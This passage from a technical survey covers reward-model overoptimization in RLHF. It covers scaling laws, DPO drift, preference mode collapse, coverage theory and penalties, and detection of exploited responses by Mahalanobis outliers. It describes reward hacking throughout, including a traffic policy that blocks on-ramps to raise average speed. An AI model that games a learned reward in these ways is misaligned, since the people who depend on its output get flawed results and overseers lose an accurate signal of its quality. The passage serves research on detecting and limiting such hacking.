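Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to optimize. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. In the three-type example, best-of-10 returns a better answer 64% of the time and a flawed one 1% of the time, and the average true reward is 0.62. Best-of-1,000 returns a flawed answer 63% of the time, and the average true reward falls to −0.90.

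Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

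With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the gold reward followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two formulas. Roughly, $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ describes how quickly further optimization reduces it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at $d=a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. The formula then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10.

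Policies could be optimized further against larger reward models before getting worse. For reinforcement learning, the same $a$ fitted every size of reward model, while $b$ shrank steadily as the model grew. More labels also helped, but the trend in the constants was less clear. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved the results, but reusing the same labels four times did not. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, and it peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

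The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but a run with the penalty had no higher gold reward than a run without it at the same KL divergence. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Under the assumptions they considered, independent noise in the scores would slow the gain but not reverse it, so it couldn't explain the decline. Their explanation is close to the hope behind labeling coverage, but they didn't measure how far any response was from the labels. KL divergence can't replace that measurement, because it measures how much probabilities have changed, not which responses became more likely. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar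 amount of optimization. They also note that a policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, or change its behavior substantially with a small, well-aimed update.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. Runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data.

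One reason a policy can move to responses nobody has scored is that the labels barely constrain the probabilities of those responses. Suppose there are three possible responses, all equally likely at the start. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody sees the third. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two have equal probabilities, whether each has 50% or each has 1% and the third has 98%. In a toy experiment with a small neural network and a single preference, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data and made even the preferred sequence less likely.

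The newest measurements concern how many labels a given amount of optimization needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and applied them to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. Their proposed law is that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

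$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Optimization beyond about $\log M$ then brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. Labels also have steeply diminishing returns: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

This formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak reward when the labels had no noise. For the smallest reward model, a plain $\log M$ fit about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact square root. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, so every response in the experiment came from the reference policy's samples.

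The theory assumes that the method for picking pairs uses no information about the rewards, which is true of k-center in a frozen embedding. It also assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a label reveals nothing about similar responses. Under those assumptions, spreading labels across the embedding space can't beat the ceiling, so any advantage has to come from true rewards that change gradually across the space. The experiments used pairs from every part of each prompt's sample and did not compare selection rules, so it is still unknown whether diversity would improve on the curve.

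### Where trained policies end up in embedding space

Direct measurements of a trained policy's location are much scarcer than measurements of its KL divergence. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) maps responses from policies trained with three methods. The paper's own method, also called DRIFT, uses responses that users complained about in real conversations as the rejected examples, and the current policy writes new preferred ones each round. SPIN uses a fixed satisfactory response as the preferred example and the policy's own response as the rejected one. Iterative DPO takes both from the current policy.

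All three started from the same Qwen model after a short warm-up on 491 pairs. For each of 50 prompts, Wang and colleagues then proceeded as follows:

1. They sampled 128 responses from each method and embedded them all with a separate Qwen embedding model.
2. They flattened the embeddings into a two-dimensional map with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbors together.
3. They computed a smooth surface over the map that is high where responses are dense and well rewarded, and defined the top 20% of the map as the high-reward region.
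4. For each method, they built the same kind of surface from its responses alone and calculated the share of the high-reward region where it passed the same threshold.

DRIFT reached the largest share with both the 7-billion and the 14-billion-parameter model, and its lead was wider with the larger one. In one example, SPIN and iterative DPO clustered in a small part of the region, while DRIFT also reached an area that the other two did not, where it organized research papers with markdown formatting. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the smaller model scored 49.1 after the warm-up. After two rounds of training on similar amounts of data, it scored 51.1 with DRIFT, 48.9 with iterative DPO and 37.9 with SPIN.

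As in the earlier example of the two companies, the policies started from the same place but ended up in different ones, because their preference pairs differed and were constructed differently. But the maps have serious limits as evidence about coverage. UMAP distorts distances, and the high-reward region includes only what at least one of the three methods produced. Wang and colleagues also didn't plot the labeled responses, so we can't tell from the maps how far any policy had moved from its labels.

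A policy's contraction is easier to see in image models. For *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, art styles, layouts and lighting. They trained the image model FLUX against HPS-v2.1, a reward model based on human preferences. Training with Flow-GRPO, a standard method, raised the learned reward from 0.310 to 0.367 but lowered the model's score for covering the requested art styles from 0.179 to 0.044. The trained model drew nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different people.

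Chen and colleagues call this preference mode collapse and trace it to the reward model's biases. HPS-v2.1 overrates smooth, glossy images, and adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers the inflated score. Their remedy, D²-Align, learns one direction in the reward model's text embedding space and uses it to correct the score of every image. Training with the corrected score raised the original reward less, to 0.343, but increased style coverage to 0.253, above its level before training. Combining HPS-v2.1 with a second reward also reduced the collapse under Flow-GRPO, with style coverage of 0.133. Both Flow-GRPO runs used the same pretrained model and training method, so the reward must account for the difference.

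A policy can collapse to a narrower range of outputs and still stay close to the labeled responses. For example, an image model that used to draw in forty styles and now draws in ten may use only styles that people have compared many times. Even if the labels cover those styles very well, the policy could still be exploiting a mistaken preference for glossy images.

Training can move other image models outside the range of images that the reference policy could produce. The exact optimum rules this out because it multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by some factor, so a probability of zero stays zero. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that practical training of image generators can break this rule. A flow model turns random noise into an image along a learned path, and a preference update changes the path itself.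 If the update pushes an endpoint even slightly off the surface of images that the pretrained model can make, the resulting image often has visible defects. Han and colleagues found such movement in a two-dimensional toy problem, and in real image models they found a loss of quality that such movement would explain. The risk is greatest with rewards that check a single feature, such as whether the text in a picture is readable.

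### Whether training leaves the base model's range

Researchers test whether the base model, the model before reinforcement learning, produces a given solution within a realistic number of attempts. Requiring that it could never produce the solution would be too strict, because language models give at least a tiny probability to nearly every sequence of words. The usual measure is pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program checks the final answer. These rewards are much more accurate than a learned reward, so the results are better evidence of where policies go than of how they exploit reward errors.

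Several recent experiments found that reinforcement learning mostly reweights responses the base model could already produce. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), it raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. The pattern was similar for factual questions in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), where trained models had a clear advantage up to 64 attempts that shrank as the number approached 256.

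In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a 4-billion-parameter base model write responses, but inserted the trained model's preferred word or word fragment wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on competition problems. The resulting responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, so a small change in probabilities early on can redirect an entire response. The trained model's openings were also much less varied, with about 3 distinct openings in 16 responses, compared with nearly 16 for the base model.

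Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same gain by sampling more heavily from responses that were already likely under the base model. This didn't work on the competition problems. That result rules out one simple kind of reweighting, but not the kind in the formula for the optimum, which favors high-reward responses even when they are unlikely.

The narrowing can also be avoided. *CurveRL* (2026) changes how much each prompt counts during training. In 9 of 10 comparisons on two small Qwen models, it beat the base model at every number of attempts, whereas GRPO, a standard algorithm, fell below the base model to varying degrees. Whether a policy spreads out or narrows depends partly on the algorithm, which no measure of labeling coverage takes into account.

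*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Reinforcement learning can make complete solutions common when the base model already produces them occasionally. A model that can do every step but never puts the steps together may give it nothing to reward. In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models that had mastered every step still failed to improve with reinforcement learning. It produced large gains once the models had been shown a modest number of worked examples of complete solutions. This fits Shang and colleagues' result that a response's own probability limits how fast that probability can grow.

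The same reasoning should apply to exploits, since a training algorithm treats an undeserved high score exactly like a deserved one. An exploit is much more likely to spread if it turns up once every few hundred responses than if the policy never samples it. Many labeling pools hold only two or three responses per prompt, but a training run may draw hundreds. After a first round of labeling, a team could search for likely exploits by drawing that many responses per prompt from the reference policy and examining those with the highest learned reward.

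## What theory requires of coverage

Most theorists who write about coverage in RLHF measure it by comparing how often the optimized policy produces a response with how often that response came up during label collection. This measure uses no embeddings or distances. A set of labels can therefore have good coverage by distance but very poor coverage by probability, or the reverse.

### Distance and probability

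Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the labeling process draws response $y$ for prompt $x$. If a team labels random samples from the reference policy, $\mu$ is just $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The largest density ratio of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

The number $C$ limits how much the reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. Suppose the squared error averages $\varepsilon^2$ over responses drawn from $\mu$. No response is more than $C$ times as common under $\pi$ as under $\mu$, so the squared error averages at most $C\varepsilon^2$ under $\pi$. A typical error of 0.1 can grow to at most 0.2 if $C$ is 4, but it could reach 10 if $C$ is 10,000.

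Tang and colleagues use a related coefficient based on an average ratio instead of the largest one, and split it into a part for prompts and a part for responses. A chatbot therefore has a coverage problem if its users ask about things annotators never saw, even before training changes its responses.

A labeled reply can be close to one of the policy's replies in embedding space even when the density ratio for the policy's reply is very large. In the shop assistant example, a reply with the wrong refund deadline might lie 0.01 from a labeled reply with the right one. If the labeling process would produce the wrong reply once in 100,000 draws and the optimized policy produces it half the time, the ratio is 50,000.

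The ratio can also be small when the labels cover the embedding space poorly. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely responses whose embeddings are perpendicular vectors of length one, so that any two are about 1.41 apart. The team labels 100 of them, and the policy doesn't change at all. The ratio is 1, the best possible value, but each of the other 900 responses is still about 1.41 from the nearest label, the largest distance between any two responses in the set. The reward model may score those 900 badly, but a test on fresh responses would measure the error, and the result would still apply to the policy. A small ratio therefore keeps the error from growing, but the error may have been large to begin with.

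Diverse selection can lower the ratio, because choosing unusual responses changes $\mu$. If a type of response makes up one in 1,000 reference samples and greedy k-center puts one of them in a batch of 50, that type makes up 2% of the labeled set. For a policy that produces this type half the time, the ratio falls from 500 to 25, although the batch still contains only one comparison involving it.

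### Fixed comparisons and fresh responses

A guarantee also has to specify which policies the labels must cover. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) distinguishes all-policy coverage from single-policy coverage. All-policy coverage means that the data cover every policy the learner could choose, which algorithms without protection against overestimation typically need. Under single-policy coverage, the data only have to cover one good policy, and the trained policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as that one.

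*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) examines what coverage two families of methods need. Offline contrastive methods, such as DPO, learn only from a fixed set of comparisons. Online RLHF, the standard method with a separate reward model, also has the policy generate new responses during training. Neither family gets new labels.

The strongest condition, global coverage, requires the density ratio to stay below some number $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every possible policy. For each response, there is a policy that always gives it, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. If a reply consists of 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies, and the least likely has a probability of at most about $10^{-470}$. Even if no probability is exactly zero, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$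 must therefore be at least about $10^{470}$, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO nevertheless needs global coverage. In their counterexample, as in the earlier DPO example, a third response is missing from the data, this time because the reference policy never produces it. Suppose the reference policy gives the other two responses a probability of 50% each and their true rewards are equal, so the best policy is the reference policy itself. With $\beta=0.1$, the reward that DPO's policy implies could be too low by just 0.01 on both. Each then gets a probability of $0.5\,e^{-0.1}$, about 45%, and the remaining 10% or so goes to the third response. The KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore infinite, although the implied reward is almost exactly right on everything in the data.

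Online RLHF prevents this by calculating the KL penalty on responses from the current policy. If the third response started to appear, the penalty would immediately outweigh any bounded reward. Suppose the learned reward always lies between $-R$ and $R$. The reference policy has no KL penalty, and moving away from it can raise the average learned reward by at most $2R$. The best policy for the penalized objective therefore has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference policy.

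Online RLHF thus needs only local coverage, which limits the density ratio for policies within that KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues show that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by an amount at most proportional to this limit times the reward model's typical error on reference responses.

They tested the explanation by adding to DPO a KL penalty on the policy's own unlabeled responses. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the GPT-4-judged win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. The result supports their account of why DPO drifts. But the new method still did worse than online RLHF, so the lack of this penalty can't explain all of the difference between DPO and online RLHF.

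Local coverage may not guarantee much either. If a policy produces some response 10% of the time and its KL divergence is 2, the density ratio for that response can be about $e^{2/0.1}=e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Song and colleagues point out this problem themselves, and suspect that single-policy coverage isn't enough for KL-penalized RLHF.

### The case for a chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence grows with the density ratio itself, while KL grows with its logarithm:

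$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right]$$

A response that has become 1,000 times as common contributes 6.9 to the average in KL and 999 to the average in chi-squared. In the earlier three-type example with $\beta=1$, the KL divergence is about 1.3 and the chi-squared divergence is about 65.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a new definition of reward hacking to derive a reason to prefer chi-squared. The definition requires the learned reward to correlate with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, such as the reference policy. Reward hacking then occurs if optimizing the learned reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. A policy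 trained to raise average speed blocked the highway on-ramps, so cars already on the highway moved freely while other cars could not get on.

If the correlation is $\rho$, and each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, their theorem is

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{learned gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the learned reward has risen by 3 standard deviations. With a chi-squared divergence of 16, the true reward must have risen by at least $(3-0.6\times4)/0.8=0.75$ standard deviations. With a divergence of 100, the bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen. The formula has no term for the spread of the labels, so better labeling can help only by raising the correlation, which Laidlaw and colleagues measure on the base policy's behavior.

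*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding a chi-squared term to a KL penalty sharply limits how common rare responses can become. If rewards range from 0 to $R$ and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best policy under KL alone can make a response up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as common as it is under the reference policy. With the chi-squared term, the limit is roughly $1+R/\beta$. When $R/\beta=10$, these limits are about 22,000 times and 11 times. A response that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts could therefore reach about 2% of the output under KL, but only about 0.001% under the combined penalty, even if the response is excellent.

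Huang and colleagues built this penalty into χPO, a variant of DPO. They prove that χPO needs only single-policy coverage when the labeled responses come from the reference policy.

The experimental evidence for the chi-squared penalty in language models is much weaker than the theory. Like Gao and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best setting for each penalty, the median of five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. That difference is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, and the choice of penalty mattered far less than whether one was used.

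For tasks with many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on which probabilities it compares. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step still pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the actions did not improve on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues got much better results by penalizing changes in how often the policy reached each combination of state and action. For an ordinary chatbot reply to a single prompt, the two penalties are equivalent.

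### When the reward is linear in the embedding

Density ratios treat each response separately, so a label on one response gives no information about another. An embedding can extend that information to other responses if similar vectors have similar rewards. The usual theoretical assumption is that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r^*(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$.

A comparison then depends only on the difference $z$ between the two feature vectors. Let $\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$ be the matrix that covariance selection builds from the labeled differences. If $\hat\theta$ contains the weights learned from the labels, the error in the predicted reward gap for a new pair satisfies

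$$\big|z^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)\big|\;\le\;\lVert z\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}\;\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_{\Sigma}$$

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) interprets the factor $\lVert z\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ as the largest possible ratio of the error on a new pair to the combined error on the labeled pairs. ActiveDPO's selection score has the same form. The factor depends only on features, so a team can calculate it before collecting any labels.

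The other factor measures how wrong the learned weights are. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) builds on earlier results to show that, with high probability, this factor grows no faster than about the square root of the number of features.

Suppose 100 labeled pairs differ by one unit of politeness and nothing else, and one pair differs by one unit of detail. Ignoring $\lambda$, $\Sigma$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A one-unit step then has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/100}=0.1$ in politeness and 1 in detail. If the error in the weights is at most 3, a predicted gap can be off by up to 3 times its uncertainty, so a predicted gap of 1 means a true gap between 0.7 and 1.3 for politeness, but anywhere from −2 to 4 for detail. Halving the uncertainty would take 3 more labels for detail and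 300 more for politeness.

A ten-unit step in politeness adds as much uncertainty as a one-unit step in detail, so straight-line distance from the labels is the wrong measure of uncertainty even if the linear assumption is true.

Linearity also allows accurate predictions about responses that nobody labeled. If annotators compare replies with zero and one unit of detail, their labels also determine the score of a reply with two units, even though its density ratio is infinite. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a coverage measure based on feature variation, which never exceeds the largest density ratio and may be far smaller. Song and colleagues prove that, with suitable features, DPO can give some probability to the best response when the data don't contain it, without making any response in the data more likely.

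Kim and colleagues go further and use the features to choose what to label. They adapt G-optimal design, which chooses measurements to minimize the largest prediction uncertainty. They can compute the design before training. With enough labels, their method then converges in two rounds, however badly the reference policy covers the target. This is probably the best theoretical argument for diverse labeling in an embedding space, but it requires features that capture everything that affects the reward.

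The embedding may also omit a feature that affects the reward, such as whether a refund deadline is correct. If a correct deadline is worth 4 points, two replies that differ only in this feature have a true reward gap of 4 but the same vector. Their difference is $z=0$, so the formula gives an uncertainty of zero and the reward model predicts no gap. The bound doesn't apply here because the reward isn't a weighted sum of the known features.

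An omitted feature can also distort the weights of the others. Suppose politeness is worth 0.2 points per unit, but in each of the 100 politeness comparisons the politer reply also has the right deadline. As labels accumulate, the learned weight for politeness approaches 4.2 because it includes the value of the right deadline. More such comparisons would reduce the calculated uncertainty without correcting the weight. A policy could then earn a high learned reward from polite replies with wrong deadlines.

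Kim and colleagues say that an extra error term can account for a reward that the features don't fully capture, but the size of that term depends on the true reward, so it can't be calculated from the embedding alone. A frozen embedding may also make the problem look worse than it is. Zhu and colleagues fix the features to simplify the analysis, but they note that InstructGPT's reward model could adjust its features during training, so it might learn to represent something that the original embedding missed.

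### Smooth rewards and the nearest label

The argument for k-center selection assumes only that nearby responses have similar rewards. Fix a prompt, and let $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r^*(y)$ be the error on response $y$. Suppose the learned reward changes by at most $\hat L$ per unit of distance and the true reward by at most $L^*$. If $\ell$ is the nearest labeled response to $u$, then

$$|e(u)|\;\le\;|e(\ell)|+(\hat L+L^*)\,\lVert\phi(u)-\phi(\ell)\rVert$$

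In the worst case, the learned and true rewards change in opposite directions between $\ell$ and $u$, so their largest possible changes add up. With an error of 0.2 at $\ell$, $\hat L=L^*=1$ and a distance of 0.5, the error at $u$ is at most 1.2. Greedy k-center reduces the largest distance to a label, and therefore the largest value of this bound. Sener and Savarese's theorem applies the same reasoning to a classifier's average loss.

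Smoothness is a weaker assumption than linearity, so a useful guarantee requires many more labels. Bringing every point of a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1 within 0.5 of a label takes at least $2^{10}=1{,}024$ labels. In 100 dimensions, it takes at least $10^{30}$. For a linear reward in 100 dimensions, the labels only have to compare responses along about 100 different directions. Real embeddings don't fill their whole space, so covering them takes fewer labels, but how many depends on the data.

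Smoothness fails if a small change in the embedding goes with a large change in quality. Suppose two replies, one with the right deadline and one with the wrong one, have true rewards of 6 and 2 and embeddings 0.01 apart. Then $L^*$ must be at least 400, and the limit on the error at a distance of 0.5 is above 200 points, which is useless when every reply is worth less than 10. If the two embeddings are identical, no constant works. A missing "not" or a single wrong character in a program could have the same effect. The learned reward may also change abruptly, especially if it comes from a large network rather than a weighted sum.

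Sometimes the text doesn't contain the information that determines its quality. For example, two shops with different refund rules could receive the same question and give the same reply, which would be right for one shop and wrong for the other. Unless the prompt includes the rules, no embedding of the question and reply can distinguish the two cases.

Preference labels pose a further problem because people don't always choose the same way. Equilbey found that the proof behind k-center requires zero loss at each labeled point for every label that could have occurred there, not just the one that did. Suppose all labels are coin flips, and a classifier sees one label and predicts it everywhere. It has zero training loss and perfectly smooth predictions, but it is wrong about half the time. Without the stricter requirement, the bound on its error would be close to zero for a large pool.

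Under the Bradley–Terry model, any finite reward gap leaves some chance of either choice. Preference labels therefore don't meet the requirement, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. The reward inequality above still holds, but the error at the nearest label may be large.

### How one label can mislead the policy

Even under the linear assumption, Zhu and colleagues prove that a reward model that accurately predicts the labeled comparisons can still lead to a poor policy. For any number of labels, there are problems on which picking the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 points on average. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the fitted reward avoids this failure if the labels cover the best policy well enough.

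Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two ways a few noisy labels can mislead training. In Type I reward hacking, a bad choice with few labels looks better than it is, and the policy moves toward it. In Type II reward hacking, a good choice with few labels looks worse than it is, so the policy loses good behavior it already had.

The proof for Type I uses three choices with rewards between 0 and 1. More than half the data concern the best choices, but one comparison involving a bad choice can be enough to mislead the policy. For any dataset of at least two labels, DPO and two related methods fall more than 0.15 short of the best available policy with a probability of at least 10%. The 10% is the product of two probabilities. An event with a one-in-$N$ chance on each of $N$ comparisons has at least a 37% chance of happening exactly once, and an annotator picks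 the worse of two choices 27% of the time when their rewards differ by 1.

In a Type II failure, training starts from the best available policy, but a good choice with few labels is rated poorly by chance, and training lowers the policy's true reward by more than 0.1. This again happens with a probability of at least 10%. Both failures can occur when the policy moves only a little, so a small KL divergence doesn't rule them out. χPO can also fail in both ways. This is consistent with the guarantee from Huang and colleagues, because that guarantee requires labels on responses from the reference policy, while Rashidinejad and Tian also allow data from other models, which developers often use.

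These results show a weakness in labeling widely scattered points once each. K-center counts a response as covered after one comparison, because its distance to the nearest label is then zero. But if the two responses' rewards differ by 1, that label is wrong 27% of the time. A majority vote of five independent annotators would be wrong about 12% of the time, but would use money that could pay for four other comparisons. Labeling similar responses can also reduce the noise if the reward is smooth, but k-center is designed to avoid choosing them.

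### Consequences for location, error and exploitation

The location prediction follows if nearly all of the reference policy's responses are near a label and the density ratio is small. Suppose 0.1% of the reference policy's responses lie farther than some chosen distance from every label. If no response can become more than 11 times as common, at most 1.1% of the optimized policy's responses lie that far away. With a KL penalty and the same $R/\beta$ of 10, the factor is 22,000, so the argument gives no useful limit. The spread of the labels affects this limit only by determining the 0.1%. The penalty and the range of the rewards determine how much that share can grow, but not where the policy goes among the labeled responses.

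The linear and smoothness arguments give only upper limits on error. Such a limit can rise with distance from the labels even if the errors are the same everywhere or largest next to a label. If the linear theory is roughly right, researchers who compare errors with straight-line distance could also miss a pattern that would appear with distance scaled by $\Sigma^{-1}$.

None of these theorems implies that exploited responses gather in the gaps between labels. The omitted deadline produces an exploited response at distance zero from a labeled reply, and a single mistaken label can produce one at the labeled response itself. Gaps are still dangerous because the labels do little to rule out an inflated score there. Filling most of them may not make the policy much safer, since one remaining overestimate can be enough for the policy to exploit, as in the three-type example.

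## Whether exploited responses stand out in representation space

Theory doesn't settle whether exploited responses lie in unusual parts of representation space, but researchers can check after training by identifying the exploited responses and measuring how far they lie from ordinary ones. In the largest such test, which covered four language models and fifteen datasets, exploited responses stood out. But the test used the internal space of a specially trained reward model, and it measured distance from the reference policy's responses instead of from the labeled responses.

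### A reward model with an information bottleneck

Reward models can learn features that merely accompany people's choices. Annotators often prefer detailed answers, for example, and detailed answers tend to be long, so a reward model may give high scores for length alone. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to prevent this by making the reward model summarize each response in a short vector and penalizing any information in the vector that doesn't help predict preferences. In the language of information theory, the aim is to maximize

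$$I(S;Y)-\beta\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the text of the responses, $Y$ the annotator's choice and $S$ the vector. The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term favors vectors that predict the choice, and the second penalizes any other information about the text. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one that scales the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

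Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for long texts, so InfoRM uses an approximation. For each response, a language model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of, typically, 128 numbers. InfoRM draws the numbers at random from the corresponding normal distributions, and a small network turns them into a reward. The training loss is the usual preference loss plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of these distributions from a standard normal distribution. For one number, that divergence is

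$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2\big)$$

A feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response incurs no penalty, because it carries no information about the response. If a response instead gives the feature a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the feature is quite informative and the penalty is about 3.8. With $\beta=0.1$, that adds 0.38 to the loss, more than half of the 0.69 that a reward model incurs on a comparison by guessing. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the predictions enough to offset its penalty. The penalty also pulls all the vectors toward one compact, roughly normal cloud, which makes unusual responses easier to define.

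Miao and colleagues ran a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and flipped a quarter of the labels. Training against a standard reward model eventually lowered the gold reward while the learned reward rose, but with InfoRM both kept rising.

Ordinary accuracy tests showed a much smaller difference. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to newer models. On held-out comparisons from the training datasets, InfoRM's accuracy was usually within half a point of a standard reward model's. On RewardBench, which contains other kinds of comparisons, InfoRM was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate.

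### Measuring how unusual a response is

To find out where a trained policy's responses lie in InfoRM's space, the 2025 extension uses the following test:

1. Sample responses from the reference policy and compute their InfoRM vectors.
2. Calculate the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of each of the trained policy's responses from the mean.
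4. Count a response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of reference responses should be that far away.

For a response with vector $s$, the distance is

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}$$

This formula is similar to the one used in covariance selection, but its matrix comes from reference responses, which may be unlabeled, rather than from labeled pairs. As in the earlier example with politeness and detail, a short step in a direction where the vectors barely vary can count for more than a long step in a direction where they vary a lot.

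If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution, their squared distances from the mean follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives the threshold for step 4. With 128 numbers per vector, the squared distance averages 128 (a distance of about 11.3), and about 1% of reference responses exceed 168 (a distance of about 13.0). Responses beyond that threshold count as outliers. Miao and colleagues call the share of a policy's responses that are outliers the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), which should be about 1% for an unchanged policy.

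Some of the separation may come from two additional processing steps. Miao and colleagues discard the most extreme reference responses so that the rest look more normally distributed, which also reduces the estimated spread. They then apply a mapping that preserves local structure and, they say, makes exploited responses easier to distinguish.

The 2024 version used a cruder measure, the Cluster Separation Index. It clusters the trained policy's responses, multiplies each cluster's size by the straight-line distance from its center to the nearest reference response, and adds up the results. A cluster of 20 responses whose center is 3 units from the nearest reference response contributes 60. Unlike MOP, the index has no natural threshold, so Miao and colleagues suggested stopping training when it suddenly changes by more than ten times its average earlier change.

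### Which responses became outliers

The 2025 experiments used Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to get a reference policy. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's existing comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and ran reinforcement learning on roughly equal numbers of prompts from the two datasets.

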